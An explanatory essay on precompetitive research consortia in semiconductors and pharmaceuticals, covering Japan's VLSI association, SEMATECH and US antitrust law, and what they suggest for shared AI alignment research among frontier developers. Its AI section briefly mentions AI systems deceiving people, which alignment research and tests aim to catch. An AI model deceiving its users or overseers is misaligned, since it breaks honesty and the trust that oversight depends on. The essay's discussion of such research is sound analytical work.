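# Precompetitive research consortia in semiconductors and pharmaceuticals, and what they suggest for shared AI alignment research

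## What precompetitive research is, and why rivals sometimes share it

Precompetitive research is research whose results rival companies agree to share, because none of them expects to win customers by owning them alone. The companies still compete over their products. They usually organise the shared research through a consortium, which they fund and steer together, often with public money. Chipmakers in Japan and the United States built large consortia in the 1970s and 1980s, and drug companies took up the idea seriously from the late 1990s. More recently, researchers and some company heads have proposed that competing AI developers pool some of their safety work.

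For example, several chip manufacturers may buy the same machine for etching circuits into silicon. Before using it in a factory, each must learn how long it runs between breakdowns and how many silicon wafers it spoils. Five companies testing separately would run much the same tests five times. The results don't help any of them win orders, because customers choose a chip for its speed, price or power use, which depend on the design and on each maker's own settings for the machine. The companies can therefore share the test results and keep their designs and settings private.

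In drugs, the equivalent might be the shape of a protein that plays a part in a disease. Many medicines work by fitting into a pocket in such a protein. To find the shape in the laboratory, researchers make the protein in pure form, grow crystals of it and record how the crystals scatter X-rays. This gives them a set of atomic coordinates, but much more work is needed to turn these into a medicine. Two companies can start from the same coordinates and arrive at different molecules, which are what they patent and sell.

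### Three questions about any consortium

The precompetitive boundary is the line between the work that members share and the work that each keeps to itself. The science does not determine where that line falls. The legal scholars Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, surveyed how the drug industry and its regulators use the word "precompetitive" and found no generally accepted definition. Some definitions depend on the kind of data or tool, and others on who takes part. Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, described "science participated in collaboratively by those who ordinarily are commercial competitors", and added that the results are meant to become public. Applied strictly, the publication requirement would exclude every consortium that keeps its results for paying members. The boundary also depends on whom one asks, because a laboratory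 technique that drug companies would happily develop together may be the entire business of a firm that sells laboratory tools.

Consortium contracts distinguish between "background", the knowledge and patents a partner brings to a project, and "results", which the project produces. A company may let its partners use its background only within the project. The results can belong to the consortium, which then licenses them, or to the member whose staff made the discovery. Some consortia adopt a no-patent policy, under which neither the consortium nor its scientists will seek patents on what they produce.

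Consortium members contribute cash or in-kind support (staff time, materials, data or equipment), and governments and charities often contribute too. The length of the commitment matters as much as the amount, since a programme that needs ten years of work is in trouble if its members can leave after two.

Collaboration is horizontal when the partners are rivals making the same product, such as two chipmakers testing a machine together. It is vertical when one partner supplies the other, such as a chipmaker working with the supplier of that machine. Vertical partners have less to fear from each other because they do not sell to the same customers.

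### Why rivals share, and what they risk

The most obvious reason for rivals to share research is to avoid duplicating work. In the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), William Spencer, chairman emeritus of the American chip consortium SEMATECH, recalled that member companies had been tackling the same problems separately and that joint work saved "a great deal of time and a great deal of money". Spencer was not a neutral source, but the argument doesn't depend much on his account.

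A spillover is the part of a firm's research benefit that other firms get without paying for it, as when engineers change jobs or competitors take products apart. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites estimates for 1981 that research in chemicals and non-electrical machinery earned society roughly twice the rate of return that it earned the firm paying for it. In scientific instruments, society's rate of return was about ten times the firm's. A firm that looks only at its own return will turn down projects that are worth doing for the industry as a whole. If the firms that stand to benefit commit their money before the work begins, they can weigh the benefit to all of them when deciding whether to fund it.

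A firm can sometimes do the research alone and sell the findings, for example through patent licences, but this has two problems. Buyers can't judge information before seeing it, and they have less reason to pay once they have seen it. Sellers also tend to set prices that shut out some firms that could have used the knowledge, even though sharing it costs very little.

Firms also share projects that are too expensive or too uncertain for any one of them, but reasonable if five split the cost equally. They share standards, such as common test methods and data formats, because a standard is worth more the more companies use it. A firm that kept one to itself would lose most of the standard's value.

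Katz and Ordover call the argument that cooperation produces more research and spreads it better "simple-minded", because one firm's research can hurt another. If a better chip from one company mainly takes sales from its rival, two companies that plan their research together have a reason to do less of it, since each now takes the other's losses into account. Economists have built formal models of when each effect is stronger. The case for sharing weakens as the research gets closer to the product.

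Companies that share research risk leaks and free-riding, in which others use the shared results without paying for them. Spencer remembered an engineer whose company had sent her to the consortium with the instruction to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". If every member followed that instruction, they would have nothing to share. One remedy is an honest broker, a neutral party that holds rivals' confidential data or samples and releases only what they agreed to. A newer one is federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model on their data without handing the data over.

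Competition authorities worry about collusion because people who meet every month to discuss research could also discuss prices. Katz and Ordover describe a subtler route, in which firms sign licences that transfer no real knowledge but charge a royalty on every unit sold. The royalties push up prices much as a cartel would. Calling a project precompetitive gives no protection against antitrust action. Contreras and Vertinsky found that no US antitrust statute, court ruling or agency guideline had ever recognised the term, although drug companies and health agencies increasingly acted as if precompetitive projects were safe from antitrust challenge.

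Finally, a consortium can harm those it leaves out. If the largest firms in an industry share a useful result among themselves, a small competitor that could not afford the fee falls further behind.

### Five firms and one project

Suppose a project costs 100, and its results are worth 30 to each of five rival firms, no matter who else has them. The results are worth 150 to the firms together, which is more than the project costs, but no firm will fund it alone because it would lose 70.

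The project is precompetitive because the results are worth the same to each firm no matter who else has them. If one firm could earn 120 by being the only one with the results, it would pay the 100 itself and keep them secret.

| Firms paying | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | Outsider's gain if results are public | Outsider's gain if results go to members only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | no outsider | no outsider |
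| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | a loss of 3, so the project fails | 0 | 0 |

If the results are public, a firm that drops out while the other four carry on gains 30 without paying, compared with 10 if it had stayed. The remaining four gain only 5 each, but they have a reason to stay, because if one more leaves, the project ends and that firm gets nothing. So in principle the arrangement can settle with four firms paying and one benefiting for free. That outcome is hard to reach because all five would like to be the firm that doesn't pay, and if two drop out at once, the project ends.

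If the results go to members only, dropping out brings 0 instead of 10, and all five stay.

Consortia have two basic designs. In a members' club, only those who pay may use the results. *Trends in Personalized Therapies in Oncology* describes a drug-industry version, in which a group of companies develops discovery tools that members can use freely. In a public commons, the consortium publishes its results for anyone to use.

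The club solves free-riding by excluding firms that don't pay, which wastes some of the research's value. Suppose one of the five firms cannot raise its 20. The other four go ahead and gain 5 each, or 20 in all. Letting the fifth firm read the results would create another 30 of value at almost no cost, but the club has to refuse, since otherwise its members would ask why they are paying. The club also depends on keeping its results from outsiders. A firm that leaves may still get part of the value by hiring a member's engineers. Once that part is worth more than 10, a third of the total, the firm gains more by leaving than by staying, and the club has the same free-riding problem as the commons.

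In a commons, firms need some other reason to pay. Outside money helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to leave. If a charity puts in 40, each firm pays 12 of the remaining 60 and has a net gain of 18, while a firm that leaves gains 30. Still, the project can now survive two departures instead of one, because three firms can cover the cost at 20 each and still gain 10. A delay also helps, by making the project a club at first and a commons later. If members see the results two years early, and two-year-old results are worth only 5, a leaver gets 5 and a member 10.

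The example also ignores differences in firm size. A company that valued the results at 110 would pay the whole bill even if everyone else could read them free. Some firms have also paid to make knowledge public because they feared someone else would patent it and charge for it. Contreras and Vertinsky describe this as the motive of the drug companies that funded a public map of human genetic variation in 1999 without getting early access to it.

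### Why a shared programme for AI alignment

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It includes training methods that make a model less likely to deceive people and tests that catch deception.

Much of this research needs access to the most capable general AI models, which belong to the frontier AI developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of the argument for a shared programme among these companies is the same as for chips and drugs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has large spillovers and heavy upfront costs, and that we should "strongly suspect" firms are supplying too little of it. This is inferred from how research markets usually behave, and nobody has measured the shortfall. The paper also suggests an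 unusual way to form a consortium. If governments made AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, the companies would in effect have bought into a joint venture on safety research.

Companies may also have too little reason to fund research that would prevent harm from faulty AI systems, because much of that harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the systems, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Pooling research does not fix this by itself, because a consortium considers a result's value to its members but not to everyone else. This seems to support public funding or regulation at least as much as cooperation between companies.

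Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could push the leading labs into a race to the bottom on safety, and lists ways they could cooperate instead, including joint testing, reports of near-misses and pooled computing power for safety work. But competition can also encourage investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefit it creates. The result is theoretical and concerns risks such as toxic output and misinformation, but the supplier's position is roughly that of a frontier developer.

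*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes research on managing AI's risks as an area of mutual interest for developers, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same airlines but collaborate on safety information and standards. An incident at one company can damage trust in all of them.

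The exception for intellectual property may be large. A model that reliably does what its user intends is a better product, so some alignment research helps win customers and fails the test for precompetitive work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites current and former lab employees who say that some safety work stays unpublished or is embargoed for a long time, though the post describes this evidence as anecdotal. One commenter gives the example of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. The commenter argues that these methods also make models more capable, so labs would not want to publish them by default.

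Felstead thinks the possibility of antitrust action may also deter labs from working together, even where the fear has little basis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone ahead with plans for their own standards body, though such a body would not have to do any research. It should be in place by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

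For research itself, both designs already have advocates. *An international collaborative hub for advancing AI safety* proposes a tiered members' club in which frontier companies that contribute substantial original research get the widest access, smaller contributors get less, and the public gets edited summaries. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues for a commons, with countries in mind more than companies. It argues that a state can publish its alignment methods without losing its lead, because they do not help anyone train a bigger model, and that everyone is safer if rivals use them. This argument may well hold for a test that detects deception, but it is much harder to believe for scalable oversight.

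## Japan's joint chip laboratories and the American response, 1976–1987

In 1975 Japan's computer makers expected IBM, their largest American rival, to launch a new generation of machines by 1980. The machines would reportedly use very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more circuitry onto each chip. Japan had also fully opened its market to imported chips in 1974 under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The government responded with a research consortium, the VLSI Technology Research Association, which ran from 1976 to 1980.

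Kiyonori Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983) traces the idea of a joint laboratory to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party rather than to the companies, drawing on interviews with participants and the association's internal records. The companies wanted subsidies they could use as they chose. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was sceptical of a joint laboratory too. In 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs, but even the paired companies had kept competing with each other. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba eventually joined, largely because they could not get the money otherwise. The plan left out Oki Electric, which was in financial trouble, and consumer electronics companies such as Sony and Sharp.

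The association spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the government lent about 30 billion, or 43 percent, interest-free. The companies had to repay the loans only once the research made a profit, and by autumn 1981 they had repaid nothing, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Industrial Policy* (1982). METI, MITI's successor, gives similar figures of 29 billion out of 73 billion yen.

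Two other estimates of the government's share differ widely. Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* puts it at 22 percent of 130 billion yen between 1975 and 1985. That is about 29 billion yen, probably the same public money as a share of a total that includes more years of company spending. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* gives 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

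### What the five companies shared

About 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies, worked in a joint laboratory. The companies argued for half a year about where to put it and settled on a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. The organisers gave the laboratory its own entrance and dining room to stop NEC from benefiting, according to *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004).

Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, ran the research. He attributes part of the project's success to choosing "fundamental and common problems" and leaving out design work close to products, in *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Three of the six research teams worked on drawing finer circuit patterns. The other three worked on silicon crystals, on processing, and on testing and devices. Every team included people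 from different companies, although one team, led by a Toshiba engineer, came mostly from Toshiba.

Agreeing on the topics took about a year of meetings, which looked like quarrels to Masato Nebashi, the association's managing director. Nebashi, a retired MITI official, spent much of the four years drinking with the researchers to get them talking, which one participant called "management by whisky". The companies kept evaluating their own staff. Kiyonori Sakakibara thinks this let researchers speak frankly, because nobody in the laboratory was evaluating them. It also kept their careers dependent on their employers, which gave them a reason to withhold information.

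Applied research took place outside the joint laboratory. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi shared one group laboratory for it, and NEC and Toshiba shared another. Both were spread across company sites, and little information passed between them. According to the National Academies, the companies did most of the project's research in their own laboratories.

### What the project produced

The project built three kinds of machine that use an electron beam to draw circuit patterns in lines a micrometre wide or less. Chipmakers normally used light for this step, called lithography, but many engineers expected light to become too coarse. Researchers also worked out how traces of carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. The association filed more than a thousand patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16 percent were for joint inventions by people at different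 companies. Tarui considered that a significant amount of interaction, but the rest came from one person or one company's staff.

The association owned the patents and at first did not make them available to outsiders. American chipmakers complained that this was unfair, and in January 1980 MITI announced that American companies could license all of them. Japanese suppliers were not members either. About fifty companies helped build experimental machines, but Sigurdson reports that suppliers such as Canon and Nikon were paid for their equipment and services and received no share of the research results.

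The bet on electron beams was premature. Engineers kept improving optical lithography, so chipmakers did not need the new method as soon as the project's planners had expected. This, along with American complaints about unfair subsidies, weakened the case for a second stage, which some researchers had hoped for from the start.

### How much of Japan's success it explains

Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988, according to METI, which attributes the rise to the project. METI also says that products using the project's results had sales of more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983, but some of those products might have sold well without those results.

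The timing only partly supports this claim. Japanese firms had already taken about 42 percent of the market for 16K memory chips, which store about 16,000 bits each, by the time of the House Ways and Means Committee's *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (1980). The project ended only in March 1980, so its finished results can hardly have been the main cause of that market share, though the companies may have used some of what they learned earlier.

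The next generation, the 64K chip, fits the claim better. Japanese firms held 70 percent of that market in 1981, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) explains why joint research could have helped. Productivity in memory chips depended heavily on lithography machines, which determined how small the patterns could be. The members could therefore concentrate on the machines without working out how dozens of manufacturing steps affected one another. Later Japanese consortia had to deal with those interactions and were much less successful.

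Some company insiders held what Sigurdson calls the "contrarian view", that the project helped only the equipment makers and that the chip companies accepted it because the government was offering money. The researchers they sent had little support from their companies' business departments. The project also concentrated on memory and neglected microprocessors and other logic chips, to which American companies later turned. Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995), as quoted by MIT Technology Review, goes further and describes the cooperation in Japanese consortia as "often nothing but a public show" that hid fierce competition.

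The association's early history supports Callon's account of the conflict, but conflict does not show that the research was useless. The equipment makers' gains may have mattered a good deal to the chipmakers who bought their machines. In the project's first years, American firms supplied most of Japan's chipmaking equipment, and imports held 70 to 80 percent of the market. By 1980 the import share had fallen to about 50 percent.

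Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, the public telephone monopoly, had begun its own chip project with Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu in 1975. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) notes that observers credited this project and the joint laboratories together with Japan's catching up. Japanese manufacturers also spoiled fewer chips, and as large diversified companies they could pay for new factories out of other businesses. Mark Shepherd, the chairman of the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, was unimpressed by the joint laboratories' budget of about $72 million a year and said that his company could and did spend as much alone.

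On this evidence, the project probably sped up Japan's progress in making memory chips, but nobody can say by how much, because we don't know how fast Japan would have progressed without it. The project may have done more to spread knowledge than to create it. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, cites one participant's view that "the weakest gained the most".

### American companies pool their money

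The first large American response was the Semiconductor Research Corporation. The chip industry's trade association sponsored its creation in 1982, with IBM vice-president Erich Bloch as chairman, according to the Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects*. The corporation collects money from chip companies to fund research by university professors and students, so rivals can share the cost without putting their own engineers in one laboratory.

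This design suited the United States better than it would have suited Japan. Mariko Sakakibara notes that Japanese universities did relatively weak research and had weak links with companies. Japanese engineers also tended to stay with one employer for life, so companies could not learn much by hiring from each other. Joint laboratories gave them a substitute for both ways of learning. American companies could already pick up knowledge through universities and through engineers changing jobs, but fear of antitrust suits had discouraged them from collaborating directly.

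The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint venture for long-term research, was closer to the Japanese model. Its leading promoter was William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, ran it from Austin, Texas. The Multinational Monitor (1984) gave its projected budget as $50 million to $100 million a year, roughly what the Japanese association had spent. Its members were American computer, chip and electronics companies, but IBM stayed out. MCC later lost members, and its board voted to dissolve it in 2000.

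### The National Cooperative Research Act

The US Congress unanimously passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984, with the Japanese project in mind. The Act gives joint research three kinds of protection, only one of which requires paperwork.

The first, which applies automatically, concerns how courts judge a joint research venture. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that companies cannot defend them by showing that they did no harm. Under the Act, courts must instead apply the "rule of reason" to joint research and weigh its actual effects on competition, including competition in research.

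The second protection reduces the damages. A company that wins a private antitrust suit can normally collect three times its loss, but if it sued a joint venture that had notified the government, it collects only the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs.

To qualify, a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing its agreement, naming its members and describing its nature and objectives. The government then publishes a short notice, usually within 30 days, and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. The venture must file again within 90 days if its membership changes.

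Members choose how much detail to give, but they have reason not to be too vague, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. If five chipmakers register a project to test etching machines and then start developing new chemicals together, they risk triple damages over the chemicals unless they file again.

Under the third protection, a plaintiff who brings a frivolous or bad-faith claim and loses has to pay the venture's legal costs.

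The Act covers basic experiments, but also prototypes and experimental production, which is more than most people would call precompetitive. Members may keep the results to themselves, patent them and sell licences, so the Act protects private research consortia as readily as those that make their results public.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 does not protect competitors who exchange information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also does not cover agreements about making or selling products, apart from marketing the venture's own patents and trade secrets. Members generally cannot use the venture to restrict each other's outside research or the licensing of outside inventions, unless the restriction is needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets. Ordinary antitrust law still applies to all of these activities.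 Even a registered research project can break the law if it harms competition unreasonably, and registration does not stop the government from investigating.

In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production. For production ventures, the limit on damages applies only if the main factories are in the United States and the controlling companies come from the United States or from countries that treat American firms equally in such ventures. Most countries meet the equal-treatment requirement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a guide for the department's staff. In 2004 Congress added organisations that develop voluntary technical standards, but it did not change how the law treats the companies that take part in them.

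The law may have mattered mainly because it reassured companies. In a 1993 finding, included in the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*, Congress said that companies may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. Ham and colleagues report that companies had registered more than 575 consortia by the end of 1995. Some of these would surely have formed without the law, since registering was cheap and any research venture had a reason to do it.

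### What Americans believed by 1987

Japan overtook the United States in the world chip market in 1986, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*. Intel and several other American companies stopped making the main type of memory chip. *Can the U.S. Semiconductor Industry Be Helped?* (Arena, 1987), a paper for a State Department seminar in March 1987, used the 1986 market shares to illustrate the industry's decline. Officials also worried that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese chips.

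Many Americans concluded that cooperation had given Japan its advantage. Samuels observed in April 1987 that what the Japanese called collaboration had until very recently been "collusion" in the United States, and cited research finding that Japan's export successes had done more than anything else to change American attitudes. Borrus, Tyson and Zysman (1984) had already made a broader case for government help, arguing in *Creating Advantage* that policy could create a competitive advantage in particular industries. The Cato Institute, by contrast, described Japan's incentives for high technology as modest compared with those of the United States.

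The chip industry and the Defense Department sided with the advocates of cooperation. In 1987 they set up SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and this time the federal government helped pay for it.

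## SEMATECH with federal money, 1987–1996

The first idea for SEMATECH was a consortium to make and sell memory chips. According to *DRAM Scam*, a critical 1992 article in Reason by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters, the American companies still selling them did not want another competitor, and IBM feared having to buy chips that nobody else wanted. The planners settled instead on joint research into manufacturing, which members could use in their own factories.

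Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987. Some, such as Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, sold chips to other companies, while IBM and AT&T made them for their own products. Together the fourteen had about 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity. Only American companies could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003).

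The argument for public money rested heavily on defence. A Pentagon task force had compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in twelve and American companies ahead in five. It proposed that the Pentagon spend $200 million a year for five years, and Congress authorised half that. Reason pointed out that the task force included people from companies that became SEMATECH members.

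### Dues, votes and borrowed engineers

SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the consortium limited the combined contribution of federal, state and local governments to half of the research costs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research on military technology, supervised the grant. Its representative attended board meetings but had no vote.

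Congress also had its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), review the consortium every year. By the end of 1991 the members had contributed $393 million and DARPA $370 million, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

A member's dues depended on its chip sales in the previous year, or on its chip purchases if it made electronic equipment. Most members paid between $1 million, the minimum, and $15 million a year. The minimum would have been 5 percent of sales for a company that sold $20 million of chips, while the computer maker NCR's dues came to 1 percent of its chip sales. Every member had one vote on the board and the same access to the technology, however much it paid.

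Members promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). A company that joined late owed dues for every year since the start. SEMATECH introduced this rule to stop companies from delaying payment until they saw whether the consortium succeeded.

In 1991, 219 of SEMATECH's 716 staff were on loan from member companies, usually for two years. They made up nearly 60 percent of the technical staff and took what they learned back to their employers. Companies that lent their best people risked losing them, so SEMATECH promised not to hire anyone permanently without the employer's consent. One company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to SEMATECH for an interview.

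Several states competed to host the consortium, and Texas won. The state provided an office building and a warehouse in Austin through its state university, and converted part of the warehouse for making chips. The production line opened in November 1988.

### Why the common production line failed

The founders planned to spend more than 80 percent of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on a complete production line where members would work out better ways to make chips. They would start with circuit lines 0.8 micrometres wide, then move to 0.5 and finally 0.35. The founders aimed for American manufacturers to lead the world again by the end of 1992.

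To start quickly, SEMATECH borrowed manufacturing processes for two kinds of memory chip, one from IBM and one from AT&T. Its engineers completed their first chips with AT&T's process in March 1989. But AT&T considered the process proprietary, and SEMATECH could not share the full sequence of steps with its other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that raising the yield, the share of chips that work, would therefore not have helped those members.

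Ham and colleagues think SEMATECH changed direction in its second year mainly because its members were reluctant to share their manufacturing processes. The members competed on those processes, so the production line fell outside precompetitive research.

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who supported SEMATECH, gave two further reasons at a National Research Council symposium. Some members had expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The consortium also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor and SEMATECH's best-known critic, told Reason magazine that he had made this second point from the beginning.

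The official explanation was that American makers of chipmaking machines would not survive without a major effort to help them. SEMATECH reached this conclusion after an internal study in early 1989 found that its members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers.

Chipmakers disliked relying on Japanese suppliers because working closely with a supplier meant showing it their designs and marketing plans, according to *A Report to Congress* by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. Chipmakers also told the council that several Japanese firms had delayed deliveries of advanced machines by two years or more. The evidence for these delays was weaker, since Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments all said they had never had trouble getting the best Japanese equipment.

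Both explanations are probably right. The study gave SEMATECH a reason to help suppliers, and the members' secrecy made work on production methods easy to cut. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) also found in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the original aim was hard to achieve.

By 1991 SEMATECH was spending about 48 percent of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. By September 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). GAO thought that if the founders had studied the suppliers' troubles at the start, they might have built a cheaper facility for testing individual machines.

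### How a supplier project worked

By April 1992, SEMATECH had announced 30 contracts for joint development projects on new machines and 13 for equipment improvement projects on existing ones.

SEMATECH's projects depended on the members agreeing on what they needed. Their engineers sat on technical boards that typically met four times a year, and the companies worked out together how well the next machines should perform and when they should be ready. This could save a supplier a lot of work. For example, Silicon Valley Group was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for one of its machines because several chipmakers had asked for their own modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems by importance, and the first ten became the standard version, which cut nine months from the development time.

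SEMATECH then signed a contract with the supplier, and in many cases the two shared the cost. The supplier could install its machine in SEMATECH's clean room, a dust-free space like those in chip factories. Most suppliers were too small to build their own. But Ham and colleagues report that suppliers worried competitors would learn their secrets in a shared building, and that SEMATECH later moved most projects to the suppliers' own sites.

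Next, engineers tested the machine in a standard procedure called qualification. They used statistically planned experiments to find its best settings, then ran it for long periods to see what performance it could sustain.

Some machines went on to a member's factory for testing in high-volume production. The member sent the performance data to SEMATECH and could buy the machine afterwards at its depreciated value. In the largest of these tests, four members tried out 14 of the American supplier GCA's steppers, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. GCA used the results in designing its next model. IBM bought its four steppers for $2.3 million, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two.

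SEMATECH also developed a standard way to calculate the full cost of a machine, including its price, its running costs and the wafers it spoils. For example, a $2 million machine that lasts five years costs $400,000 a year to buy. If it handles 200,000 wafers a year, each worth $500 by that stage, and spoils 1 percent of them, the loss is $1 million a year. A more expensive machine that spoils half as many could easily be the better buy. At least eight members adopted the method, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software.

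Rivals could agree on this work because testing a machine they all bought did not reveal how each company combined more than a hundred manufacturing steps to make a chip. Suppliers also had good reason to follow a specification that most of their American customers had agreed on. One member told GAO that SEMATECH could get suppliers to standardise in a way that no single chipmaker could.

As a side benefit of the meetings, many members discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets, and Moore said companies could then avoid some dead ends in their own research.

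### Who owned the inventions and who could buy the machines

An inventor's employer generally owned the patent, SEMATECH's general counsel explained in *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997). If a Motorola engineer on loan to SEMATECH invented a better way to polish wafers, Motorola owned the patent and every other member received a royalty-free licence. Motorola could also license the patent to outsiders, but not on terms that shut out other members.

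SEMATECH owned its permanent employees' inventions, and members could use the patents on them free of charge. Outsiders needed the board's approval for a licence, and by January 1997 none had received one. SEMATECH held about 70 patents by then, according to Dunn, though Ham and colleagues count 89 from 1989 to 1996. It had used them only defensively, to make sure nobody could block members from using technology they had paid for.

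In supplier projects, the supplier generally owned the inventions. The Defense Department could use SEMATECH's own technology on the same terms as a member, and could pass it to contractors for defence work but not for commercial use.

The rules on buying the machines caused more trouble. At first, SEMATECH's contracts gave members the exclusive right to buy a new or improved machine for one year. This gave them a head start and a reason to keep paying dues. But it also meant that the suppliers, which the consortium was supposed to be rescuing, couldn't sell the machine to anyone else that year, including Japanese chipmakers. Japan was then buying 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment.

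In 1991 SEMATECH replaced members' year of exclusive access to the machines with a right to order and receive them first. Once a machine was ready for market, the supplier could sell it to anyone. Rockwell, one of the members, pointed out that American chipmakers could catch up with Japan only if their suppliers were competitive, but that sales of the best American machines to Japanese chipmakers reduced any advantage the members gained.

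This change moved SEMATECH some way from a members' club towards a commons. A club can easily keep a research report to itself, but restricting access to a machine is much harder when its maker needs other customers.

### GAO's assessment in 1992

GAO concluded in September 1992 that SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. SEMATECH appeared on schedule to demonstrate 0.35-micrometre manufacturing with only American equipment by the end of the year. That would bring the American industry level with Japan in equipment, but not ahead. GAO thought the original promise of world leadership within five years had been unrealistic.

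Japanese factories still had lower costs per chip because more of their chips worked. VLSI Research, a market research firm, gave GAO these average yields:

| Year | United States (%) | Japan (%) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with reducing the gap from 15 points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. It is hard to give the supplier projects most of the credit, because the gap shrank by 8 points between 1987 and 1989 and by only 2 more after that. SEMATECH had signed only eleven contracts with suppliers by September 1989, and even in mid-1992 GAO noted that the resulting advanced equipment was only beginning to reach chipmakers. Members may have learned from each other earlier, but much of the improvement probably came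 from the companies' own efforts.

The decline in American chipmakers' share of the world market had also slowed, and their share rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to SEMATECH. AT&T warned that American companies usually held their share during recessions and lost it when the market recovered.

There was better evidence that SEMATECH had changed what members bought. Motorola had expected to equip a new factory mostly with foreign machines, but almost 80 percent of the equipment would now be American. Intel planned to spend an extra $150 million on American equipment and materials instead of buying abroad. GAO interviewed 26 suppliers, and 23 said their relations with member companies had improved.

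The members disagreed about whether they were getting their money's worth. Six said they were at least breaking even, and two more said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Two were disappointed, and three gave examples of benefits but no overall answer. Micron Technology, which was about to leave, did not reply.

Much of this evidence came from written answers by SEMATECH and its members, who were asking Congress for more money at the time. GAO did not estimate what the same companies would have achieved without the consortium. Economists later tried to do so by comparing the research spending of members and non-members. GAO also warned that it was uncertain whether another industry could repeat the result.

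### The critics and the companies that left

Rodgers saw SEMATECH as a club for the industry's largest companies, with taxpayers paying half the bill. In *Semiconductor Subsidies*, Rodgers (2025) writes that his company, Cypress, could not afford the dues. He told Congress in July 1991 that SEMATECH was harming companies like Cypress in two ways, which he called "holdback" and "kickback".

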